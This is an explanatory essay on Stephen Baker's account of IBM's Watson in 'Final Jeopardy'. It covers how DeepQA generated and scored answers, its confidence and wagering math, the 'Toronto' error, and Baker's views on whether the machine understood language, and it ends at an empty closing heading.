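# Stephen Baker on Watson's intelligence and its limits in "Final Jeopardy"

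## What was Watson, and how did Baker explain the way it reached an answer?

Watson was a computer system that IBM built to play Jeopardy!, an American television quiz show. In a match broadcast in February 2011, it beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the two most successful human players in the show's history. Watson was a project in question answering, a branch of computing that builds systems to give an exact answer to a question in ordinary language, rather than a list of documents as a search engine does. David Ferrucci led the IBM team, which named its software design DeepQA and for a long time called the machine Blue J.

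Stephen Baker, who had been BusinessWeek's senior technology writer for a decade, told Watson's story in "Final Jeopardy: Man vs. Machine and the Quest to Know Everything". He spent a year behind the scenes with the engineers, according to Innovation Toronto's *What makes Watson work?*. Ferrucci (2013) recalls that IBM hosted the match on 14 January 2011. It aired a month later. Publishers Weekly (2011) reviewed the book on 14 February without having seen the last chapter, which covers the games themselves. According to Planet MySQL, the book came out before the broadcast and Baker finished it in the days afterwards.

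On Jeopardy!, the host reads a clue phrased as a statement, and a player gives a response phrased as a question. Three players compete, and the first to buzz after the host finishes reading may respond. A correct response adds the clue's dollar value to the player's score, while a wrong one subtracts it and reopens the clue to the others. Each game also has three hidden Daily Doubles, on which only the player who picked the clue may respond, after placing a bet. The game ends with Final Jeopardy, a single clue on which every player bets and responds. For Watson's match, IBM and the producers left out clues that used pictures or sound, and Watson had no web access during play. It finished the two games with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter.

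Two games are weak evidence of skill because the result depends so much on who finds the Daily Doubles. Baker made this point in *What's up with Watson?*, a blog post answering readers of a newspaper excerpt, and offered a better measure. In the autumn of 2010, Watson played 56 practice games against players of tournament standard and won nearly 7 in 10. IBM's count is slightly different. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2013) reports 55 games and 39 wins, or 70.9 percent; one more loss would match Baker's figures. Watson had won 47 of 73 earlier games against ordinary contestants. One practice opponent, writing in McKinsey's *Changing the game*, said the early opposition was weak because Jeopardy! wanted to stall the machine's development.

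Baker also wrote that Watson was most vulnerable in the Final Jeopardy round, and IBM's figures support him rather strongly. The percentages that Tesauro and colleagues give imply that Watson led going into that round in 49 of 55 games. In 30 of those, it had more than twice its nearest rival's score and could not lose. In the other 19, a rival could still catch it, and it won at most 9 of them. Human leaders in the same position on the broadcast show won about 65 percent of the time, though against weaker rivals than Watson's.

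### Why the machine needed a measure of confidence

Because a wrong response costs money, a good player has to know when to keep quiet. Baker illustrated this with the story of a program called Basement Baseline, which a book excerpt on the technology site Gizmodo tells in full. In *Could Watson Have Been Defeated by Homebrew?*, Baker writes that early in 2007 Ferrucci worried that a lone hacker with free software might build a Jeopardy! machine before IBM did. To test this, he gave James Fan, a newly hired researcher, 500 old clues and one month to build such a machine alone.

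As a shortcut, Fan typed clues into Google and looked at which Wikipedia page came up first, since the subject of that page was sometimes the correct response. For example, a jokey clue that mentioned the story "A Hunger Artist" and the name Max Brod led to the page on Franz Kafka. The trick worked once or twice in ten tries. Fan added other features, but he ran out of time before he could build a way to gauge confidence, by which IBM meant the machine's estimate of the chance, from 0 to 100 percent, that an answer was correct. Without that estimate, the program had no basis for choosing when to buzz.

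In March 2007 the team compared Fan's program with Piquant, IBM's established question-answering system. According to Baker, Piquant got 30 percent of the clues right. It had high confidence on only 5 percent of them, and on those it was right 47 percent of the time. Fan's program did almost as well on several measures.

*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010), the IBM team's main technical overview, also reports that Piquant got 47 percent right on the 5 percent of clues where it was most confident. Over all 500 clues, however, it reports 13 percent, not Baker's 30. His figure probably comes from Piquant's score of about 33 percent in the question-answering contests of the Text Retrieval Conference, a government-sponsored series with much simpler questions. The lower number makes Baker's story more coherent, because if Piquant managed only 13 percent, a search trick that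 worked once or twice in ten tries was already level with a system on which four people had worked for six years.

Ferrucci and colleagues use two imaginary systems to show why confidence estimates matter. Both systems have the right answer to 40 percent of the clues, but one has perfect confidence estimates and the other has none. Suppose each responds to half of a set of 100 clues. The first picks the 40 it has right and 10 others, for a success rate of 80 percent. The second can only pick at random, and gets 20 right and 30 wrong. If every clue has the same dollar value, the first system gains the value of 30 clues and the second loses the value of 10.

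Past human winners had typically responded to between 40 and 50 percent of the clues in a game and got 85 to 95 percent of those right. During his run of 74 straight wins, Jennings responded to an average of 62 percent of the clues and got 92 percent of those right.

### The North Korea clue

*The programmer's dilemma*, a magazine version of material from the book, contains Baker's fullest account of Watson's method. It follows a single clue from start to finish. The clue, in the category Diplomatic Relations, asked which of the four countries without diplomatic ties to the United States is farthest north.

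A first group of programs analyzed the clue's grammar. They diagrammed the sentence and determined that "the United States" meant the country and not, say, its Olympic basketball team. They also produced more than one reading of the clue, some simple and some complex. One program looked for the answer type, the kind of thing the answer should be, and found that "the one" referred to a country. According to Baker, this cut the possible answers to 194.

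Then many searches ran at once. One program, which borrowed a method from genome research, matched strings of words in the clue against strings in stored texts. Another searched for the documents that shared the most keywords with the clue. Another searched for rhymes, which was useless here but might have helped with a different clue. Meanwhile, the software compared the clue with thousands of earlier ones to work out what kind it was.

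This clue was nested, meaning it contained a smaller question inside a larger one. A recently written program split it in two, first finding the four countries (Bhutan, Cuba, Iran and North Korea) and then comparing their geographical coordinates. At this early stage of the project, the machine took almost an hour to produce its candidate answers, the possible responses it collects before judging them. Most were garbage, but they included North Korea.

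The last step was to judge the candidate answer, North Korea. It started with above-average confidence because the program that produced it had a good record on nested clues. Confidence rose when Watson found North Korea on lists of countries. Watson then put the name into a plain sentence, saying roughly that North Korea has no diplomatic relations with the United States, and looked for similar sentences in its stored texts. The matches raised confidence enough for Watson to bet.

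Ferrucci called this "massive redundancy". A person who hears the clue goes more or less straight to the relevant knowledge. Baker explained that Blue J had no such starting point, so it searched everywhere, and cheap processors made the wasted work affordable.

Ferrucci and colleagues explain more clearly than Baker another reason the engineers had for this waste. If the correct answer is missing from the candidates, no later stage can recover it. DeepQA therefore gathered several hundred candidates per clue, but the correct one was among the top 250 for only about 85 percent of clues. A quick test, such as whether the candidate looked like the right type of answer, then cut the field to roughly 100. The system searched its sources again for each remaining candidate, with the candidate's name added to the query, and more than 50 scoring programs rated the results. Early versions needed two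 hours per clue on one processor. The machine that played on television divided the work among 2,880 processor cores and needed about three seconds.

IBM's overview uses the same North Korea clue as Baker and supports most of his account. Watson did use a genome method (the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which biologists use to compare sequences), and it did turn the clue into a statement. Baker's remark about the 194 countries is slightly oversimplified. DeepQA could draw candidates from a fixed list for a few answer types, including "country", but it mostly treated type as one piece of evidence among many. It had to, because a sample of 20,000 clues contained 2,500 different answer types, and about 12 percent of the clues named no type. Baker's own list of garbage candidates, which includes failed rhymes, shows that the machine had not really narrowed its search to countries.

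Baker's larger simplification was in how answers were judged. He described programs that each searched for their own answer and then competed to see whose was best. In DeepQA, searching and evidence scoring were mostly separate jobs, and many scorers rated the same candidate. Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate this with a clue about a man who received a presidential pardon on 8 September 1974. The system finds the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." A scorer that counts shared words rates Ford and Nixon about equally, and so does the Smith-Waterman scorer. A third scorer compares grammatical structure and favours Nixon because he, like the man in the clue, is the one pardoned. The system chooses Nixon by combining the scores rather than relying on any single scorer.

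The nested clue is a similar case. Baker credited one clever program with finding the four countries and choosing among them. In IBM's description, a program detects that the clue should be split into an inner and an outer question, and the whole system then runs once on each.

### From many scores to one probability

Watson had to combine the results of a type check, a word count and a grammar match, each on a different scale. Baker explained that the software kept a statistical record of how well each program did on each of more than 50 types of clue, and weighted its results accordingly. The program for anagrams would carry great weight on an anagram and almost none elsewhere. Baker's explanation is fair, but it leaves out the mathematics.

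The method was logistic regression, a standard statistical technique for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Gondek, Lally and colleagues, in *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA*, give the formula:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots + \beta_M x_M)}}$$

Each $x$ is one score for one candidate answer, and each $\beta$ is the weight the system gives that score. The term $\beta_0$ is a fixed starting value. The formula multiplies every score by its weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a confidence between 0 and 1.

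The team used a training procedure to set the weights instead of choosing them by hand. They ran the system on about 25,000 old clues with known answers, which yielded 5.7 million pairs of clue and candidate, each with 550 scores. The procedure then found the weights that best separated the right candidates from the wrong ones. Murdock and Tesauro add in *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson* that the team also tried neural networks, decision trees and other methods, but this fairly simple one consistently worked best.

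An example with invented numbers shows how the formula produces the climb in confidence that Baker described. The starting value is −4. For North Korea, the nested-clue method and the country check each have a weight of 1.5 and a score of 1. The sentence search has a weight of 2.5 and a score of 0.8, so it adds 2.

| Evidence included (invented numbers) | Running total | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
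| None | −4.0 | 2% |
| Came from the nested-clue method | −2.5 | 8% |
| Is a country | −1.0 | 27% |
| Similar sentences found | +1.0 | 73% |

Cuba, with the same country score, a sentence score of 0.4 and nothing from the nested-clue method, would total −1.5, which gives it an 18 percent chance of being right. The low starting point is realistic because wrong candidates outnumbered right ones in the training data by about 94 to 1.

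The real procedure had seven phases, according to Gondek and colleagues, and most of them trained a new model on the previous phase's results. An early phase kept the best 100 candidates and a later one kept the best five. Another merged different names for the same thing, combining the evidence for "J.F.K." with the evidence for "John F. Kennedy", for example. These refinements, together with better handling of missing scores, raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points over a single round of logistic regression.

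Baker's "record on each type of clue" corresponds to the separate sets of weights that the system had for certain classes of clue, such as puzzles, dates and numbers. Most other clues went through a default set. People chose the classes, and Gondek and colleagues list far fewer than 50. Training fits all the weights together rather than counting each scorer's wins and losses, so a scorer that is often right may still get a small weight if other scorers already supply the same information.

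Still, Baker explained this more accurately than IBM's later publicity did. IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion* says that confidence rose with the number of algorithms that independently arrived at the same answer. By that account, fifty poor algorithms would count for more than one good one. In Baker's version, how much Watson relied on an algorithm depended on its past performance with similar clues, which is what made the method work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Watson's DeepQA Architecture* similarly describes a system that learned which of its parts work best for a given question.

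### When to buzz

Once the machine has a confidence figure, it needs a buzz threshold, the level below which it stays silent. The basic case is simple. If a clue is worth $V$ dollars and the chance of being right is $p$, the average result of responding is

$$pV - (1-p)V = (2p-1)V,$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above one half. At 70 percent confidence a 1,000-dollar clue is worth 400 dollars on average. At 40 percent it loses 200. Tesauro and colleagues confirm that Watson's default threshold was close to 50 percent.

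This works only if the confidence figures are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the answers are right. For example, about 70 percent of the answers given 70 percent confidence should be correct. Watson was slightly overconfident around the 50 percent mark, where the decision to buzz is most delicate.

Money is also only a means to winning, and silence has a price, because it leaves the clue to the opponents. Tesauro and colleagues work this out for a typical human contestant early in a game. Let $G$ be the gain in the chance of winning from a correct response, and $N$ the change to expect from staying silent, which is negative. A wrong response costs about $G$ and then leaves the clue to the others, which costs about $N$ as well. Buzzing at confidence $c$ is the better choice when

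$$cG + (1-c)(N-G) \geq N, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad c \geq \frac{G}{2G-N}.$$

For a 1,000-dollar clue in the first round, they estimate $G$ at 3.25 percentage points and $N$ at −0.96, which puts the threshold at about 44 percent. Former contestants who played against Watson thought even 50 percent was too low, and some objected loudly. The team kept 50. That was probably a sensible compromise, given the overconfidence and because a wrong response often reveals the right one to the next player.

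Near the end of a game, the confidence threshold for buzzing could change a lot. Tesauro and colleagues give the example of the last clue before the Final Jeopardy round, worth 2,000 dollars, with the opponents on 13,000 and 6,600. Watson should buzz at 12 percent confidence if its score is just under 13,000, but wait for 65 percent if it is just over, because it then has first place to protect. In one practice game the right threshold was zero, because Watson had nothing to lose by guessing. It had 28,000 dollars, its nearest rival had 13,500 and the clue was worth 800. A correct response would put the game out of reach, and a wrong one would leave Watson with 27,200, still more than double the rival's score.

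In his North Korea article, Baker says only that the machine reached enough confidence for a bet. He doesn't mention that the confidence Watson required depended on the score. The omission does no harm for that clue, but it can leave the impression that Watson had one fixed standard. On Daily Doubles and in Final Jeopardy, no threshold applied because the player has to respond, which is how Watson came to answer "Toronto" in a category on US cities.

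Television viewers could follow some of this on an answer panel, which showed Watson's top candidate answers and its confidence in each. According to an excerpt from the book's last chapter on the site Readers Entertainment, the show nearly went without the panel because the host, Alex Trebek, feared it would distract people from a familiar format. Ferrucci was horrified at the idea, because he believed millions of viewers would conclude that someone had fed the machine the answers. While Trebek was at lunch during a visit in November 2010, Ferrucci had his technicians take the panel down. After one game Trebek asked for it back, and he later said that watching Watson without it was "boring as hell".

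## Why did Watson answer "Toronto", and what did Baker learn from its errors?

The first game of the televised match ended with a clue in the category "U.S. Cities" about a city whose largest airport "is named for a World War II hero" and whose second largest is named for a World War II battle. The correct response was Chicago, where O'Hare airport is named for Edward O'Hare, a navy pilot, and Midway for the 1942 Battle of Midway. Jennings and Rutter both got it right. The audience gasped when Watson answered "What is Toronto?????"

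Baker gave his fullest explanation ten days after the broadcast in *The best books on Watson*, an interview with Sophie Roell. He first explained that the software had learned from statistics on old games that a category's name is often a poor guide to the response. His example is a category on American novelists with a clue about a masterpiece featuring Holden Caulfield, where the right response is a book, *The Catcher in the Rye*, rather than a novelist. The category name "U.S. Cities" therefore did little to limit the search to the United States.

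Watson also never reached complete certainty about what a clue meant, so it would have been a mistake to discard every candidate that conflicted with its reading. Baker described the wide search, across North America and the rest of the world, as a hedge against misreading the clue.

The search then failed to find a good candidate. In the most speculative part of his account, Baker thought Watson probably didn't connect Midway with the battle, which would have left Chicago with only half of its evidence. The wording may have made the connection harder, since the second half of the clue leaves out "airport" and "named", which a person fills in from the first half without noticing.

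Since the Final Jeopardy round requires a response, Watson gave its top candidate despite its low confidence.

### How confident was it?

In a Huffington Post article quoted in Mind Matters' *Why did Watson think Toronto was in the U.S.A.?*, Baker put Watson's confidence at 14 percent for Toronto and 11 percent for Chicago. The first news reports put it at about 30 percent for Toronto. Those reports, in eWeek (Rashid 2011, *IBM's Watson Wins in 'Jeopardy,' Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography*) and ABC News (Heussner 2011, *Watson Takes Lead in Day 2 of 'Jeopardy! Match*), were both relaying an explanation by Ferrucci on an IBM blog, so they amount to one source.

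Ferrucci (2011) himself later gave the lower figure in *Smartest Machine*, where he answered viewers' questions for the broadcaster PBS on 28 February. He listed Toronto at 14 percent and Chicago at 11, as Baker does. The 14 percent figure is almost certainly right.

It's less clear where the 30 percent came from. It may have been Watson's estimate, based only on the category title, of its chance of answering the clue correctly. Ferrucci mentioned the number while explaining Watson's bet, and players bet before they see the clue. This is only a guess, but it would explain both figures.

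### Ferrucci's explanation and the airports

Ferrucci agreed with Baker that Watson gave little weight to category names, and he supported this with eight old clues from categories about cities. For one, from an earlier "U.S. Cities" category, contestants had to name the game played at an annual tournament in St. Petersburg, Florida (shuffleboard). Another was about the location that made Rochester, New York, grow (the Erie Canal). A program that accepted only cities as responses would have missed all eight.

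However, a human player would notice a difference between these clues and the airport clue. Each of the eight already names a city, so the response has to be something else. The airport clue says only "its", and the player can tell what "it" is only from the category. The New Atlantis (2011) similarly objected that some categories plainly do fix the kind of response, and that Watson probably had no way to tell from a clue's wording when they did.

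A test that Ferrucci reported supports the objection. When the clue was reworded to say "This U.S. City", Watson ranked Chicago first, with higher confidence. The software evidently had the facts it needed to prefer an American city but gave them too little weight when the clue had its original wording.

This explains why Watson didn't reject Toronto, but not why it ranked Toronto above every other city. Baker says little about that. Ferrucci's first suggestion, on the night of the broadcast, was that several American towns are called Toronto and that the Canadian one has a baseball team in the American League. Time's *Why Did Watson Think Toronto Is A U.S. City on 'Jeopardy!'?* noted that the Toronto in Illinois is too small to have an airport. Such facts could have helped Toronto pass as a US city, but as Mind Matters pointed out, they don't connect it with the clue.

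Ferrucci later gave a better explanation, saying that Watson had found more World War II evidence for Toronto because of its Lester Pearson airport. His colleagues Chris Welty and Adam Lally had already given a similar explanation at a public screening. According to GeekDad's *What's With Watson's Weird Bets?* (2011), they said Watson looked for cities with airports whose names had some link to the war.

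The evidence for Toronto can't have been good, because the city fits neither half of the clue. One of its airports is named for Lester Pearson, a Canadian prime minister who won the Nobel Peace Prize. He served in the First World War until a London bus hit him. The other is officially named for Billy Bishop, a hero of the First World War, as the blog post *Watson, come here, I want you* notes. Baker told Roell that the city had a couple of airports named after World War I heroes, which is right about Bishop but overstates Pearson's record. Ferrucci's "World War II evidence" probably came from texts that mention both Pearson and that war, since Pearson was a diplomat at the time. Such texts could raise a word-matching score even though Pearson was not a war hero.

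### Why Baker defended the flexibility

Baker thought the flexibility behind the mistake was worth having. He asked Roell to imagine a clue about a male rock star of the 1970s, famous for the song "School's Out". A traditional program with a list of women's names would reject Alice Cooper, and it would reject the novelist Evelyn Waugh for the same reason. Watson had no such absolute rule, so enough other evidence could outweigh an apparent mismatch.

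The same flexibility once led Watson to answer "Richard Nixon" when the correct response was a first lady. When a television viewer asked why the words of the clue hadn't excluded him, Baker replied in *Nova's documentary on IBM's Jeopardy machine* that the correct response to a clue containing the words "First Lady" may be her husband. Watson was never 100 percent certain that it had understood a clue, so it could never definitively rule out a response.

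The Alice Cooper example proves less than Baker wanted it to. A first name is fairly weak evidence of a person's sex, so a good program should let other evidence outweigh it. Toronto's location in Canada is very strong evidence that it isn't a US city. A program could give the location much more weight than the name, and so keep Alice Cooper while dropping Toronto. Watson came close to doing this when the words "U.S. City" were in the clue itself.

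### The $947 bet

The mistake cost Watson only the $947 it had bet, less than 3 percent of its total. IEEE Spectrum's *Watson AI Crushes Humans in Second Round of Jeopardy* gives the scores before the bet as $36,681 for Watson, $5,400 for Rutter and $2,400 for Jennings. Watson finished the game more than $25,000 ahead.

Watson made its bet before it received the clue, so its low confidence in "Toronto" had no effect on the bet. Ferrucci therefore can't have been quite right when he praised the bet that night as the act of a machine that knew it didn't know the answer.

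Watson did have the category title. Tesauro (2011), in *Watson's wagering strategies*, explains that a statistical model used the title to predict Watson's accuracy, based on its results in thousands of old Final Jeopardy categories. Tesauro and colleagues name US Cities, which Trebek had called an easy category, as one in which Watson's confidence was unusually low, along with US Presidents and Shakespeare.

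The score was the other reason for caution. Watson had a huge lead and a second game still to play, so a big bet would have risked a lot for little gain.

A Daily Double shows most clearly how the software combined the two considerations. Let $S$ be Watson's score, $b$ the bet and $p$ the estimated chance of a correct response. Let $V$ be the chance of winning the game from a given score, taking into account the opponents' scores and how much of the game remains. The value of a bet is then

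$$E(b) = p\,V(S+b) + (1-p)\,V(S-b).$$

The software worked this out for each bet it considered. For most of the game, $V$ came from a neural network the team had trained on millions of simulated games. In one practice game, Watson had $11,000 and each opponent had $4,200. Watson had answered four out of four clues correctly in the category, which gave it an estimated 75 percent chance of getting the Daily Double right. By the formula, the best bet was about $9,300. With a 45 percent chance, the best bet would have been the $5 minimum, and with an 85 percent chance, the whole $11,000.

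Watson bet $6,700 because the team had added limits on risk. Ferrucci recalls being unhappy with the huge bets the software made in practice games. They were right on average, but any one of them could go badly wrong. In this case the limits lowered Watson's estimated chance of winning only from 76.6 to 76.4 percent.

For the first Final Jeopardy round of the televised match, the software used the same approach with a different goal. It valued each outcome by Watson's chances in the whole two-game match, with full credit for finishing first and half for second. Tesauro and colleagues don't derive the figure of $947, but they explain why Watson's bets were such odd amounts. In practice games, the software had evaluated only multiples of $100 for Daily Doubles. By the time of the match, it was fast enough to evaluate every dollar amount.

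According to Rashid, Baker said that human players consider their rivals' scores and their own gut feeling when they bet, while Watson's calculations were strictly based on confidence. The claim about Watson is wrong, because a change in any player's score can change the best bet for the same confidence $p$. Rashid was paraphrasing, so the simplification may not be Baker's.

### The "dumb team" and the choice to guess

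IBM had worried about this kind of embarrassment for some time. In the Huffington Post article, Baker says his book describes a group known as the "dumb team", which tried to steer Watson away from gaffes. The danger was greatest in Final Jeopardy, where the clues are also more complex. The team considered having Watson say that it didn't know, but decided to let it guess. In Streets of Toronto's *How to wallop Watson, the Jeopardy! machine*, Baker says they had it add question marks to show that the response was only a guess.

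Guessing was the right decision as far as the game goes, because once a player has placed a bet, "I don't know" loses as much as a wrong response. With $947 at stake and a 14 percent chance of being right, guessing was worth about $265 more on average than giving up. Earlier in the same game, Watson had said it would guess, at 32 percent confidence, and had been right.

The error could still hurt IBM's reputation. Baker told Roell that people have common sense when they guess and that Watson "utterly lacks it". A person who knew nothing about the airports would at least have named an American city.

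Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, face a similar choice. Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025) that these models state falsehoods confidently partly because most tests reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore one that sometimes answers "I don't know". Final Jeopardy also rewards guessing once the bets are in. Kalai and colleagues proposed that tests should state a confidence target $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. With a target of 50 percent, a wrong answer loses one point, as much as a correct one earns, which is how Jeopardy! scores an ordinary clue. With a target of 90 percent, a wrong answer loses nine points.

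### Watson's other errors

"Toronto" was a mild error by Watson's standards. Baker told Streets of Toronto that the answer was at least a North American city, whereas Watson had once confused Oliver Twist with the Pet Shop Boys, a British pop duo. Baker told many of these stories because they were funny and seldom explained what caused the errors, so sorting them by cause takes some guesswork.

Several came from a mistake about the answer type, as "Toronto" did. Richard Nixon is one example. Another is a clue from the televised match about the "anatomical oddity" of the gymnast George Eyser, who was missing a leg. Watson answered "leg". Lieberman (2011), an AI researcher at MIT, reports in *Watson on Jeopardy, Part 2* that Ferrucci blamed the difficulty of the word "oddity", because recognising what is odd requires knowing what is normal. Lieberman saw a deeper problem with learning from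 text, which was that Watson couldn't tell whether a sentence in its sources recorded an ordinary fact or one mentioned because it was unusual.

The "Malcolm Ten" error, which Kirkus Reviews (2011) mentions in its review of the book, looks simpler. Watson presumably read the X in Malcolm X as a Roman numeral, a mistake that a programmer can fix with one rule.

In other cases, Watson seems to have followed a loose association between words. *'Watson' has serious limitations* (Baker, 2011) describes a clue about a famous French bacteriologist, for which the correct answer was Louis Pasteur. After nearly two hours, an early version of the machine answered *How Tasty Was My Little Frenchman*, the title of a 1971 Brazilian film about cannibals. The link was probably just the word "French". The Pet Shop Boys answer may be another example, but neither Baker's interview nor the Kirkus review gives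 the clue.

Watson had a different problem with clues that needed several steps. Baker's example asks for the number of Wonders of the World multiplied by the number of commandments. The response is 70, but Watson was unlikely to find a sentence stating this, so it would have had to find the seven and the ten separately and multiply them. The New Atlantis counts the airport clue as a failure of this kind as well as a misreading of the category. In Ferrucci's test, Watson found Chicago once the clue included "This U.S. City", with no extra help in combining the two airports, which suggests that the category mattered more.

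At least one televised blunder had little to do with language. Jennings wrongly answered that a clue referred to the 1920s. Watson did not receive its opponents' responses, so it buzzed in and gave the same answer.

Viewers saw many more of Watson's wrong candidate answers than it spoke aloud. For a clue about Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, the answer panel showed "Harry Potter" in first place at 37 percent. Watson stayed silent because its confidence was low, but it could also be confident in a wrong answer. It had 79 percent confidence in "eavesdropper" for a clue whose correct answer was "eavesdropping".

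Baker wrote that Watson still blundered at least once or twice a game, and that each blunder gave the researchers something to correct. He came to be surprised that it didn't make more, given how foreign human language and knowledge were to it. He thought the errors would matter less in practical uses if a person read the whole list of candidates. He told Roell that a scientist who got ten suggestions from such a machine could ignore the stupid ones and follow up one or two good ones. That works well when the bad suggestions are as easy to spot as Toronto in a list of American cities, but a plausible wrong suggestion would be much harder to catch.

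## Did Baker think Watson understood anything, and how did he compare it with a human mind?

Watson beat champions but made errors that no person would make, so Baker had trouble deciding which verbs to use for it. He discussed this in his blog post on the Nova television documentary, which called Watson "he", while the book treats the machine as a thing. Baker accepted that Watson arguably does not think, know or remember, and said he had tried to avoid those words in the book. He allowed himself "process", "calculate", "recall" and "estimate". He had argued with people about whether such processing counts as thinking, but chose not to dwell on the question in the book.

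"Estimate" is the safest of these verbs, because Watson's confidence was a statistical estimate in the ordinary sense. "Recall" is hard to tell apart from "remember".

Baker didn't quite keep to his rule in the published excerpts. In the one on Gizmodo Australia, he writes that James Fan's one-month program "didn't know what it knew". In the article adapted from the book, he writes that Blue J "did not yet know" that North Korea was correct, and mentions the team's effort to get the machine's "thinking straight". He calls the answer panel "a window into Watson's thinking" in the excerpt from the last chapter, on Readers Entertainment. He was looser still in interviews. He told Roell that Watson was aware, "statistically at least", that category names can mislead, but he told Streets of Toronto that it utterly lacked awareness.

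In remarks that The Marginalian quotes, Baker says many people at IBM worried that the public would find Watson frightening, so the company limited its human qualities. It gave Watson a friendly male voice with a mechanical overtone and a face with no eyes, nose or mouth. Baker noticed that opponents still responded to Watson as another human, and not always a friendly one.

### Two senses of "understand"

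Baker most plainly denied that Watson understood anything in *I'll take human ingenuity for $2,000*, which the Los Angeles Times published on 15 February 2011, during the televised match. An updated version followed on 20 February, after Watson had won. "It knows nothing," Baker wrote in both. When Watson answered "Othello", he wrote, the title was only a combination of ones and zeros that correlated with the results of millions of calculations. Statistically, the word was highly likely to go with "tragedy", "captain" and "Moor". In his view, Watson understood those words no better than Google did, or a parrot that had grown up in a household of Elizabethan scholars.

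Elsewhere Baker seems to say the opposite. In an interview the week before the match aired, he called Watson a very sophisticated machine "that understands language". In *Watson, the Computer Jeopardy! Champion, and the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he told Cook that one new thing about Watson was "its comprehension of tricky English". A Goodreads review quotes the book as saying that a new generation of computers "can understand ordinary English". Even the newspaper article, one paragraph after mentioning the parrot, refers to Watson's ability "to make sense of questions".

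In the article, Watson is no better than Google, but in the remarks on The Marginalian, the two are "very different animals", because Google needs a person to phrase the request clearly and then find the answer on a web page, while Watson "has to make sense of the English itself".

Most of these statements are consistent if "understand" has two meanings. One is working out what a clue asks for well enough to answer it. The blog Shakespeare Teacher (2011) used roughly this definition to avoid a philosophical argument, counting Watson as understanding a clue if it could give the correct response or at least a reasonable guess. This kind of understanding comes in degrees, and a test can measure it. Baker told Roell that Watson got about 85 percent of the questions right. The other meaning is grasping what the words are about, so that "tragedy" brings to mind more than other words, and Baker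 denied that Watson had this kind of understanding at all.

Baker said in an interview before the match that a person notices a pun and uses it as a hint, while Watson usually detected only that part of the clue fitted awkwardly, and then ignored that part. He gave the example of a 1997 clue about a Bat Cave in "this capital of Ontario", where visitors walk through a tunnel among 3,000 vinyl and wax bats. At least one of Watson's programs picked out "capital of Ontario", and Watson correctly answered "Toronto" without needing to know what a bat is.

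Another clue from the same interview is harder: in 1984 "his grandson succeeded his daughter" as prime minister of his country. The response is Nehru, the first prime minister of India. The words "father" and "grandfather" never appear in the clue, so the machine has to work out that it is looking for a man who was both. Baker said this required immense sophistication.

A parrot could not do this, because it can only repeat what it has heard, while Watson handled clues it had never received. The parrot comparison is therefore fair to Watson's grasp of meaning but not to its ability to work out a question. The Othello example also leaves out that Watson did more than match words that often occur together, as its grammar test on the clue about Nixon's pardon shows.

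The two kinds of understanding are not fully independent, however. Some clues are hard to answer without knowing what the words are about, and several of Baker's examples of what Watson lacked involve such clues.

### What was missing

Baker thought that Watson lacked, first of all, concepts. In the interview before the match, he said that a four-year-old somehow figures out that a chihuahua and a Great Dane are both dogs, while people have to teach a computer such things, which takes a lot of work. He added that nobody had taught Watson such facts, and that it got its responses by analyzing data, most of it written English.

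The excerpt on Gizmodo Australia describes what programs usually use in place of concepts. People easily tell George Washington from the bridge named after him because they know that bridges don't give inaugural addresses and presidents seldom have half-hour delays at rush hour. A program has to take a sentence apart and then consult an ontology, a large reference list of things, actions and the relations between them. There, "finger" belongs to human anatomy, next to "hand" and "thumb", and goes with verbs such as "to point". If "the finger" is the object of "to give", a good ontology steers the program towards insults.

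Baker slightly overstates his case when he says that nobody had taught Watson such things, because Watson did use lists, for example to check that North Korea is a country. It could presumably also have found a sentence saying that a chihuahua is a dog. The dog example is about how a child learns what a dog is. A child who has seen some dogs can recognize an unfamiliar breed without being told, but Watson, which worked only with text, had no comparable way to form a category from examples.

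Watson also lacked a body. The newspaper article gives the clue "Look in this direction and you'll see the wainscoting". Wainscoting is wooden panelling on the lower part of a wall, so the correct response is "What is down?" According to Baker, Watson struggled with the clue because the answer comes from human experience rather than data, and only a contestant with a body was likely to get it.

The clue is certainly hard for a machine like Watson, but perhaps for a different reason. Someone who had never seen wainscoting could read in a dictionary that it covers the lower part of a wall, reason that a standing person looks down at it, and answer correctly. Watson's sources probably included the definition but no sentence connecting it to the direction of a person's gaze. If so, Watson was missing a step of reasoning that having a body makes easy but that text might also supply. Baker partly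 concedes this when he adds that the clue "requires thought".

Baker illustrated Watson's lack of awareness when Streets of Toronto asked him for the best way to beat it. He suggested leaving the Jeopardy! format and asking "What's today?" or "Where are we?" Watson would search millions of documents for references to time and place, and would never recognize that the question was about its own situation.

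These questions do expose a gap, but a mobile phone can answer both with a clock and a satellite receiver, and few people would call the phone aware. IBM built Watson without any such source of information about its surroundings. Baker describes a more telling failure in passing, which is that Watson would treat a question about the here and now as another question about the contents of its library.

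Finally, Watson could not reason from the facts it found. Baker contrasted Watson with Project HALO, which he described to Cook. Vulcan, a technology incubator run by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, launched the project several years before Watson's match. It aimed to teach a computer enough chemistry to pass advanced placement tests, the American exams that let high-school students earn university credit. People entered the relationships between chemicals by hand, and the program could draw conclusions from them. It would assume, for example, that water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius. Baker said Watson could easily find a sentence stating that fact but could conclude nothing from it.

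Teaching HALO to do this was expensive, and it could do nothing outside the small area it had been taught. Watson's designers chose breadth instead and built a machine that could attempt almost any subject but reason about very few. Baker's "no conclusions" slightly understates what Watson could do. On the North Korea clue, it compared the positions of four countries and picked the northernmost, which is a small piece of reasoning. But it could do so only because a programmer had foreseen clues of that form. Baker also told Roell that Watson had no understanding of causal relationships, and no programmer could have foreseen all of those.

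### Searching, buzzing and knowing that one knows

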